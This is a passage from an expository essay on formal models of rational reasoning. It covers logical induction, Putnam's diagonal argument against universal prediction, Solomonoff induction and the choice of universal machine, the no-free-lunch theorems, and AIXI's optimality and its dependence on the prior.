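In one example sequence, the *n*th sentence states that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the position of that digit grows very quickly with *n*. The sentences are easy to write down, but the theorem prover takes far longer than *n* days to prove or disprove the *n*th one. About a tenth of them should be true.

Suppose the market's price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* keeps falling below 8 cents, and a trader buys whenever it does. If no efficient strategy can pick out digits that are more or less likely to be 7s, about a tenth of the sentences the trader buys will be true, so a hundred shares will cost less than $8 and pay about $10. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled sentences, and waits for the prover before buying again. It can lose only a finite amount to bad luck, because the proportion of true sentences settles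 down to a tenth, while it keeps making about $2 per hundred shares forever, so it exploits the market.

If the price kept rising above 12 cents, a trader could sell instead, taking in at least $12 for every hundred shares and paying out about $10. The same argument works for any fixed gap above or below 10 cents, so prices in a market that meets the criterion must converge to 10 cents. The price of each individual sentence still eventually goes to $0 or $1 once the prover has settled it.

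The result assumes that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's own prices, finds a pattern in these digits. Nobody has proved this for π. If an efficient way to predict the digits existed, traders would use it, and the prices would have to follow the pattern.

### What the criterion guarantees

Markets that meet the criterion are called *logical inductors*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other properties of these markets in much the same way, by constructing a trader that would profit if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are fully coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The reasoner therefore approaches the standard set by probability theory, but doesn't meet it on any given day.

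A logical inductor learns patterns well before the prover confirms them, whereas coherence in the limit alone would allow absurd prices in the meantime. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, with a proof of this for each input but no single proof for all inputs. The price on day *n* of "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if running the program would take vastly longer. The sum of the separate prices of the three outputs also approaches 1 while the actual output is still unknown. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

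Calibration gives the reasoner, or anyone relying on it, grounds for treating its prices as probabilities. Among sentences priced at about 80 cents, about 80 per cent are true, provided that this proportion settles down as more sentences are counted. It may not settle if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block's sentences are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, the proportion of true sentences is far above half. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to the price.

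A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later prices. Its price today matches the price it expects to set later, so it can't predict which way further thought will move it. Supposing that its later price for a sentence will exceed 0.95, its estimate for that sentence is at least 0.95, even if today's price is low. This lets the reasoner defer to its later prices. The theorem allows an exception for sentences that refer to those prices, since some of them are false precisely when the later price is high.

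The method lacks an attractive property that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, namely that a reasoner who sees every instance of a generalisation confirmed should become certain of the generalisation. No computable method can have this property and also be coherent in the limit.

### The cost, and the sense of "optimal"

The algorithm takes far too much computation to use. It finds each day's prices by going through possible sets of prices one by one and checking each set against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that the combined trader deals in. With 100 such sentences there can be 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, the same number that ruled out a full probability table. The algorithm also has to run more traders each day, with ever larger time limits, so its running time outgrows every fixed power of *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but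 ultimately impractical". They note that a narrower class of traders, such as those that run in time proportional to *n*², would give an inductor that needs less computation but is less capable.

Even with enough computing power to run the algorithm, there is no guarantee that its prices will be accurate on any particular day. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to 0 on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a bounded amount from one bad day. The same holds for any finite number of bad days, including the first million. The theorems about learning patterns establish that the error eventually falls below any given size, but they set no limit on how long this takes.

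"Optimal" therefore has an unusual meaning here. The criterion rules out price sequences with a flaw that an efficient program could profit from forever, rather than ranking all sequences and selecting the best. Many different sequences pass, including ones that disagree about Goldbach's conjecture for the next thousand years. The criterion also limits the traders' computing time but not the reasoner's. An actual program can meet this standard, unlike that of perfect Bayesian rationality, but the standard gives little help to someone who must set odds soon.

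### From belief to choice

Logical induction produces credences but doesn't choose actions or decide which sentences are worth thinking about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar test directly to choices. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, it picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but never learns what reward the other options would have given.

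One of their examples shows that logical omniscience can be contradictory as well as unrealistic. An agent that is a program chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the program chooses the sure payment in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it will take the sure payment, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that option instead. If it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the sure payment. No agent can therefore satisfy standard decision theory in this problem.

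In place of traders, Oesterheld and colleagues use *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each problem and promise a reward for taking it. The class of hypotheses could be all efficient programs, or all programs of eight megabytes. The agent also estimates its own reward each time, and it has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
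- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and in those tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that each problem offers either a known payment *x* or the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises *x*. The payment always yields that amount, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so the agent can't reject it either. Similar hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 or *x*, whichever is larger, and by the first condition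 its average reward can't fall short of its average estimate in the long run. The agent can only achieve this by taking the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and the payment when *x* is above 0.5, with exceptions whose frequency falls to zero.

The paradoxical offer also stops being a problem. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always correct, so an agent that meets the conditions learns to take that payment almost every time. The agent doesn't need a consistent belief about what the alternative would have paid.

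Computationally limited agents can satisfy both conditions, and they avoid Dutch books in the limit. The guarantees again apply only in the long run, and they cover only the reward from the present problem, ignoring effects on later problems. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could prescribe the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they may settle on any of a wide range of outcomes, and the criterion doesn't determine which. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, they may cooperate.

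Recent work on games between programs also draws on the original theory. FairBot, for example, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to open problems for mathematicians, points out that such programs either find a proof within their budget or don't, and presents logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability in between.

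### Could anyone train such a system?

An objection from machine learning is that logical induction has no obvious continuous version. Designers can train a neural network because its error varies smoothly with its parameters, so a procedure can adjust all of them slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The traders in a logical inductor respond smoothly to prices, but the algorithm takes the traders from a list of separate programs and finds the prices by exhaustive search, and neither step provides a direction in which to improve. If every method that works at scale relies on smooth adjustment, logical induction may explain little about how capable systems reason. Such systems might instead learn to handle logic as a skill, as people learn to do sums on paper.

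The theorems about self-trust offer a partial reply. A logical inductor keeps its current prices in line with its forecasts of its later prices. This resembles *bootstrapping* in reinforcement learning, where a system trains its early estimates on its own later ones. The resemblance may be a starting point, but it doesn't provide a training method.

Garrabrant and colleagues never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. Solomonoff induction uses many predictors, rewards the accurate ones and penalises complexity, an approach now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will supply a similar approach for reasoning about logical facts.

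## The search for a universal method of prediction

The laws of probability place almost no constraints on an agent's prior, so two coherent people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A universal method of prediction would give them a single starting point that works well whatever the evidence turns out to be. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic*, looked for such a method in logic. He argued that probability, in one of its two main senses, is a logical relation between two sentences, such as a hypothesis and a report of the evidence, and he called this relation the degree of confirmation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he took inductive inference to be simply the determination of this degree.

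One function that Carnap proposed predicts the next observation by counting past ones. Suppose a row of 1s and 0s records whether each raven observed so far was black. If *s* of the first *n* ravens were black, the function gives the next one a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being black. This probability is 1/2 before any observations and 11/12 after ten black ravens in a row.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

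In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no function of this kind could capture scientific reasoning. He required the function to detect any pattern that a program could generate, meaning that from some point on it must give the pattern's next bit a probability above 1/2. He also required it to be computable, because otherwise it would not be a usable method. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, gives a short version of the proof that no function can meet both requirements.

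For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. The program contains the predictor's code and produces the sequence one bit at a time. At each step, it runs the predictor on the bits so far and outputs the bit that the predictor rates less likely, or a 1 if the predictor rates them equally. The predictor therefore never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, although anyone who ran the program could predict every bit correctly.

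Carnap's counting function shows how simple the troublesome sequence can be. The function starts by giving a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That returns the probability to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. The result is 10 repeated forever, which the function can't learn because it counts the 1s and ignores their order. A designer could add alternation to the patterns that the function detects, but the improved predictor would fail on a different diagonal sequence.

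Carnap replied that his published systems did not assume any order among the things observed. For ordered data, he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This excludes one of Putnam's examples, a law that red things occupy the prime-numbered positions, which Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously. In the essay Carnap was replying to, Putnam had claimed that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of them must be able to do so too.

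Putnam also thought that scientists could avoid this problem by proposing hypotheses, discarding those that the evidence refutes, and predicting with the first survivor on the list. If somebody ever proposes the true hypothesis, this procedure will eventually adopt it and keep it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, points out that the procedure depends on whoever supplies the hypotheses. Any program that supplies them will leave out some computable ones. A Bayesian with the same outside supply could do equally well by giving each hypothesis a positive prior. Putnam's argument therefore applies to every fixed rule that turns past observations into predictions, not just to Carnap's.

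### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, took up Carnap's question and applied the universal Turing machine to it. He wanted a predictor at least as good as any other anyone might propose. Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970.

Call the machine U, and feed it random bits as its program, one for each toss of a fair coin. M(*x*) is the probability that U's output begins with the string *x*. Any particular program *p* with a length of ℓ(*p*) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so

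M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over all programs that make U print *x*, whatever they print afterwards. A program ends, for this purpose, at the last bit that U has read when it finishes printing *x*, which avoids counting the same tosses twice. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth to the sum, and a 20-bit program about a millionth.

The probability that 1 comes next after *x* is M(*x*1)/M(*x*). This is conditionalisation, since programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum and the others keep their relative weights. Suppose only two programs fitted the data 0101010101. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever, and the other is 20 bits long and prints only 1s after the tenth bit. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 would be 1,024/1,025.

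Hutter (2007) claims in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian framework with a unique and universal prior, M. One advantage he lists is that M can confirm general laws, such as the law that all ravens are black. Carnap's counting function never gives this law a high probability. After *n* black ravens, it gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1) that the next *k* are also black, and this falls towards zero as *k* grows. If each black raven is recorded as a 1, M gives positive weight to a program that prints 1s forever, so after enough black ravens its probability for the law approaches 1.

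### A limit on total error

The main argument for M is a guarantee about its errors. Let a *source* μ be a rule that gives the probability of each next bit, and let K(μ) be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, states the crucial inequality, known as dominance:

M(*x*) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(*x*), for every string *x* and every computable source μ.

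M may give the data a lower probability than the true source does, but by at most a fixed factor, no matter how long the data are. Suppose first that the source produces one definite sequence, and that the shortest program that outputs it is 100 bits long.

1. That program alone contributes 2^(−100) to the sum, so M never gives the sequence so far a lower probability than this.
2. This probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to the actual bits, one after another. If *a* stands for each of these in turn, the total of −ln *a* is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3.
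3. The squared error on a bit is (1 − *a*)², which is never more than half of −ln *a*. The squared errors therefore add up to at most about 34.7 over all time.

The same product limits the number of bad predictions. Each time M gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times. A computable predictor makes a bad prediction of this kind for every bit of its diagonal sequence.

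If the source is random, like a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the error is the gap between M's probability and the true one. Dominance implies that the expected value of ln(μ(*x*)/M(*x*)) is at most K(μ) × ln 2. This quantity splits into one term for each bit, and each term is at least twice the expected squared gap. The total expected squared error is therefore at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

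plus a constant that depends on U but not on the source. For K(μ) = 100 bits, the main term is again about 34.7. An infinite series of errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities, except on sequences that have probability zero under the source.

The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. A gap of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so a limit of 34.7 allows about 3,470 such gaps on average. The gaps may come late, for instance if the source follows a simple rule for a billion bits and then switches to another. The guarantee also assumes that the source is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not bound by the computational limits of statisticians.

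### Why no program can make these predictions

M is not computable. One can approximate M(*x*) from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding each program's weight once it has printed *x*. But nobody can tell in general whether a program that has not yet printed *x* ever will, so nobody knows how much weight is still missing. The predictions are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two numbers whose estimates both keep rising. A later estimate of the ratio may therefore be worse than an earlier one.

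A better definition would not remove the problem, because no computable predictor dominates all computable sources. Hutter proves this with a version of Putnam's argument. The predictor gives the first *n* bits of its diagonal sequence a probability of at most about 2^(−*n*), while the source that produces the sequence gives them probability 1. The ratio between the two probabilities doubles with every bit, so no constant can bound it.

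Levin's formulation resembles a standard way to avoid diagonal arguments, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains with functions on whole numbers. No program can list every function that some program computes for all inputs. Given such a list, one could define a new function by taking the *i*th function's value at *i* and adding 1, and this function would be computable but differ from every function on the list. If the list may also contain programs that sometimes run forever, the argument fails, because the *i*th program may return nothing to add 1 to. Levin similarly widened the class of sources to include those that one can only approximate from below, and let their probabilities add up to less than 1, because the program behind a source may stop printing. M dominates every source in this wider class and also belongs to it.

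Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails for M's predictions. If one could approximate them from below, one could write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above 1/2, then write a 0 and start again. This would produce a computable sequence on which M favoured the wrong bit infinitely often, which the convergence guarantee rules out. M's predictions therefore cannot be approximated from below, and similar arguments defeat attempts to widen the class further.

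A user who needs a prediction by noon has to stop the calculation by then. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and has its own diagonal sequence. If no program can decide when to stop, the procedure is no more usable than M is. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right and that there is no universal prediction method. This seems right if a method has to be something a person or a machine could follow. Sterkenburg also notes that anyone willing to give up computability could mix all the computable sources, which gives the same kind of convergence with ordinary probabilities. The error bound is still a theorem about what an unlimited predictor could learn.

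### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses among those that fit the evidence. Shorter programs have more weight in M, so the error bound may look like a proof that the advice is sound.

Sterkenburg denies this, because the proof relies only on dominance, and a mixture dominates every source to which it gives positive weight. If the true source has weight *w*, the total expected squared error is at most ½ ln(1/*w*). If a source of K bits has weight 2^(−K), the bound is about 3.5 for a 10-bit source and about 347 for a 1,000-bit source. Swapping the two weights would swap the bounds, but the predictor would still converge whichever source was true.

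M's connection with program length also depends on how one describes M. If the machine reads tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one, two programs of the same length can have different weights. Yet all suitable universal machines together still give the same family of predictors.

In a weak sense, every prior over infinitely many hypotheses favours short programs. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above one in a million, and sufficiently long programs must all fall below that. But this also holds for a prior that favours longer programs among the first million, so it isn't a reason to expect the world to be simple.

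Hutter gives a stronger argument in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. He compares the weights 2^(−K) with any rival weights that a short program can generate, and finds that switching to 2^(−K) raises the error bound by at most a small constant. This helps someone who can't choose between many priors. But it shows only that these weights are a safe choice among priors with short programs, and which programs count as short depends on the machine.

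### The choice of machine

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which builds the agent AIXI on Solomonoff's theory, presents the prior as the solution to the old question of how to choose prior probabilities. But there are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own version of the prior, M. One machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so complexities measured on the two differ by at most the length of the longer of the two interpreters. If that interpreter is 1,000 bits long, changing machines adds at most about 347 to the error bound.

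That constant can exceed any finite run of data. Suppose the data are 10,000 mornings on which the sun rose, and that M on an ordinary machine U gives this record a probability of 1/1,000. A second machine, V, reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, V prints 10,000 sunrises and then darkness forever. If it is 0, V runs the rest of the program as U would. V is universal, since it can run any of U's programs with one extra bit. But the one-bit program has a weight of 1/2, while all of U's programs together give the record only 1/2,000. After 10,000 sunrises, the predictor based on V gives darkness a probability of at least 1,000/1,001.

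One more sunrise rules out the special program, and V's predictions then match U's exactly, but someone could have built a different machine for that longer record. If two machines are fixed before the data grow, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero, but Sterkenburg notes that choosing the machines after the data can make the difference in complexity as large as one likes.

The machine V looks contrived because its instructions have an arbitrary record built into them, but rejecting it for that reason presupposes some other language in which those instructions are long. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a most natural machine. Because the theory justifies all the machines equally, those arguments would have to come from outside it, and they would look much like arguments for particular assumptions about the world.

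Defenders can also reply that predictors based on any two machines converge to the truth, and so to each other, if the source is computable. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the incomputable predictors converge, but different computable approximations to them need not. So a defender who answers the charge of incomputability by pointing to approximations can't also rely on convergence to answer the charge of arbitrariness. Sterkenburg adds that, with a suitable machine and suitable time limits, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M. This weakens the case for using M as a model for machine learning, because both good and bad methods count as approximations to it.

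### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published another set of impossibility results, the *no-free-lunch theorems*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces them with the example of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three days, which gives eight possible histories. An algorithm guesses each morning from the days before, and each sequence of right and wrong guesses fits exactly one history. Every algorithm is therefore right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. Its average error across the eight histories is 1/2, whether it predicts that tomorrow will be like today or different.

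The theorems extend this to classification, where an algorithm learns from labelled examples and then labels new cases. Every algorithm has the same error on cases outside the training data when averaged over all the ways the world might be. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert illustrates the result with two scientists who choose among the same algorithms. One uses cross-validation, testing each algorithm on data held back from its training and keeping the best, while the other runs the same test and keeps the worst. The theorems imply that there is no reason to prefer the first scientist's hypothesis without making assumptions about the world.

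This average gives every possible world the same weight. Critics soon pointed out that this makes learning impossible by assumption, because the chance that a new kind of bowl is tasty stays at one half however many bowls one has tasted. Carnap had rejected the same distribution in 1950 because it amounts to never letting experience affect expectations. Wolpert argued that the uniform weighting is typical, since as many priors favour one algorithm as favour its rival, and that anyone who prefers an algorithm must justify a prior that suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting priors equally makes the same assumption again, about priors instead of worlds. They argue that Wolpert must explain why any distribution over possible worlds should be used to compare algorithms.

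A weaker result, which does not assume a uniform distribution, is that for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Putnam's argument is an example, in which the situation is the diagonal sequence and the better algorithm is the program that generates it. M avoids Putnam's version only because M is not an algorithm and its guarantee is limited to computable sources. The uniform distribution is no special problem for M, because a fair coin is a computable source and M learns to give each bit a probability close to 1/2.

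The theorems seem to conflict with learning theory, a branch of mathematics that includes proofs that some algorithms are better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user chooses. One such method, *empirical risk minimisation*, takes a set of candidate classifiers and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training examples. If there are *N* candidates and *n* examples, drawn independently from one distribution, the expected error rate of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln *N* / 2*n*). With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is less than 2 percentage points. If a method instead picks the candidate with the most errors, its expected error rate is within the same margin of the worst candidate's. Empirical risk minimisation is therefore provably better given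 the model, unless the candidates' error rates hardly differ.

Under the assumptions of the original theorems, the candidates hardly differ. If fair coin tosses determine the labels of a very large number of cases, each of the 1,000 candidates will be wrong on about half of them. The guarantee still holds, but it is worthless because the best candidate is almost as bad as the worst.

The justification is therefore conditional. People who have reason to think their model contains a good classifier also have reason to expect this method to find one nearly as good. They still have to defend their choice of model, perhaps by citing earlier experience, which involved its own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress soon leads beyond machine learning to David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past.

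## AIXI and the attempt to define an optimal agent

Solomonoff's predictor M forecasts a sequence without affecting it. An agent has a harder task, because its choices change what it sees next. In 2000 Hutter extended the theory to agents by defining AIXI. AIXI mixes all computable environments, much as M mixes all computable sources, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter intended it as a formal standard for artificial general intelligence that left almost nothing for a designer to adjust.

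### From prediction to action

At each step *t*, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and the environment returns a percept *e*ₜ, made up of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, either over a fixed lifetime of *m* steps or over an infinite one in which later rewards count for less, so that the total stays finite.

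An environment ν gives a probability to each series of percepts for each series of actions, written ν(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ). The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which it only receives. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of environments:

ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ).

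The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below, and environments with shorter programs weigh more. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. For a lifetime of *m* steps, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write out this kind of optimal choice in full. Applied to ξ, it makes the action at step *t*

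argmax over *a*ₜ of Σ(*e*ₜ) max(*a*ₜ₊₁) Σ(*e*ₜ₊₁) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*e*ₘ) [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ] × ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ).

Under this formula, the agent lists every percept that might follow each action it could take now. For each of those percepts, it finds the best next action, lists what might follow that, and continues to the end of its lifetime. It adds up the rewards along each branch and weights the total by the probability that ξ gives to the whole series of percepts, including those already received. It then takes the action with the highest weighted sum. The formula needs no separate learning step, because environments that contradict the percepts so far contribute nothing.

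A small example shows how AIXI explores. Suppose the mixture held only two environments, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Button A gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Button B always gives 0 in the first environment and always gives 1 in the second. With one step left, the agent presses A, since B's expected reward is only 0.4. With two steps left, pressing A twice gives a total of 1. If the agent tries B first, there is a 0.4 chance that it gets 1 and can press B again for another 1, and a 0.6 chance that it gets 0 and switches to A for 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.1, so the agent tries B. It accepts a lower expected reward on the first step only because it expects the information to more than make up the difference on the second.

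An optimal agent can also be defined without a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, and shows that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning roughly that a long enough beginning of a history settles its utility to any desired accuracy. If the function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose that pressing a button for the first time at step *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting one more step is always better than pressing now, but waiting forever is worth nothing, so no policy is optimal.

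### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Hutter took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in 2007 they turned this into a number. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the policy's value in environment ν at the start of its life. The score is the policy's average success across environments, with simple environments counting most. It always lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the mixture contains one environment that pays 1 forever and another that pays 0 forever, whatever the agent does.

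*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI has the highest possible score, but this follows directly from the definitions. The score is a policy's value in ξ, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in ξ.

No program can implement AIXI exactly, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that programs can score arbitrarily close to it. If each reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. A program could copy AIXI's actions for those steps from a table, act arbitrarily afterwards, and score within 0.01 of AIXI. Even with only two possible percepts, the table would have about 10¹³⁸ entries, and no general method exists for calculating them.

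### In what sense is AIXI optimal?

Hutter and others proposed several definitions of optimality for an agent that does not know its environment in advance. Leike and Hutter test whether AIXI meets these definitions over the class of all computable environments.

| Sense of "optimal" | What it requires | How AIXI does |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Meets it, but so does every policy |
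| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest Legg-Hutter score | Meets it only if the score and AIXI use the same universal machine |
| Self-optimisation | Performance that approaches the best possible in every environment | Fails, as any policy must in so wide a class |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from the best value still available shrinks to zero on average over time | Fails |

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. If a rival beats a policy in some environment, the two must at some point choose different actions there after the same history. A second environment can replay this history and then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that makes the original policy's choice, and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so its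 gain in the first environment comes with a loss in the second. The second environment is computable even if the policy isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

The Legg-Hutter score ranks policies, but the ranking depends on the universal machine used to measure program lengths. Suppose AIXI, defined with an ordinary machine, takes *a* as its first action. One can build a second machine that gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where starting with *a* leads to a reward of 0 forever and starting with any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. When the second machine is used to compute the score, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99.

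### Two bad priors

Changing the universal Turing machine also changes AIXI, since its prior comes from the machine. Leike and Hutter construct two universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly, even though both give every computable environment a positive weight.

Under the *indifference prior*, every policy is optimal. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and lives for *m* steps. The universal machine that defines the prior uses the first *m* bits of any program as a key. At each step it flips the agent's action if the corresponding bit of the key is 1, then passes the action to the rest of the program, which runs on an ordinary machine. The bits of the key are fair coin tosses, so the rest of the program is equally likely to receive 0 or 1 whichever the agent chooses. AIXI therefore calculates that its actions have no effect on its rewards, and its behaviour depends entirely on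 how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and because the effect disappears if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy that one cares to choose. Let π be that policy, and let "hell" be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once it deviates. The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. (The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than 1.)

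With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so the odds are ten to one in favour of hell.

1. While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior predict the same percepts. No evidence favours either, and the odds stay at ten to one. Hell has a probability of 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and the ordinary mixture has a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091.
2. If the agent deviates, hell pays nothing, and the ordinary mixture can pay at most 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.091.
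3. If the agent obeys, its expected reward is whatever the ordinary mixture predicts for π.

The agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Suppose π is "always pull the left lever", which gives a reward of 0.2 each time, while the right lever would give 0.9. Once the agent has learned the left lever's reward, it will pull that lever forever. Even a million pulls will not change the odds it assigns to the hell hypothesis, because that hypothesis predicts the same rewards from the left lever as the alternative does.

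With a smaller ε, the agent follows π even when π's expected reward is close to zero. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable dogmatic prior brings AIXI's value arbitrarily close to π's in every environment. If π scores near the bottom of the ordinary Legg-Hutter intelligence scale, so does this version of AIXI. Conversely, there is a machine for which the Legg-Hutter measure gives the policy of doing nothing a nearly maximal score.

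One could require that an ordinary machine and any acceptable machine can run each other's programs through short interpreters, but this would exclude only some dogmatic machines. For ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. For an ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the interpreter needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, ε and the policy π. The requirement would therefore rule out dogmas about complicated policies, but hardly one about "do nothing". It also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a natural machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but failed because the probability distribution he sought does not exist.

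### Why a bad prior can last

Solomonoff's M also depends on the choice of machine, but changing the machine raises the bound on M's total error by only a constant. The choice matters less for M than for AIXI because a predictor observes the next bit whatever it predicted, so it eventually gets evidence against every false hypothesis that affects its predictions.

An agent sees only the results of what it does. The agent at the left lever would learn that hell is false if it pulled the right lever once, but it never does because it believes in hell. AIXI's predictions about its own policy converge to the truth, so it learns exactly how much reward it will get from the left lever, but its predictions about actions it doesn't take need not improve. For this reason, AIXI has no counterpart to the theorem that limits the effect of changing machines.

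AIXI can do badly even at predicting a sequence if it considers rewards beyond the next step. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π is a policy that gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior in favour of π, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, whereas random guessing would earn 1/2. If AIXI considers only the next reward, the threat of hell afterwards doesn't affect its choices, and it predicts well.

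The problem does not arise in an *ergodic Markov decision process*, an environment whose future depends only on its current state and the agent's action, and in which no mistake permanently cuts the agent off from any state. This excludes hell, which the agent can never leave. In such an environment, if the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, the policy that is best under its prior eventually performs as well as the best policy for the true environment.

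### Adding exploration

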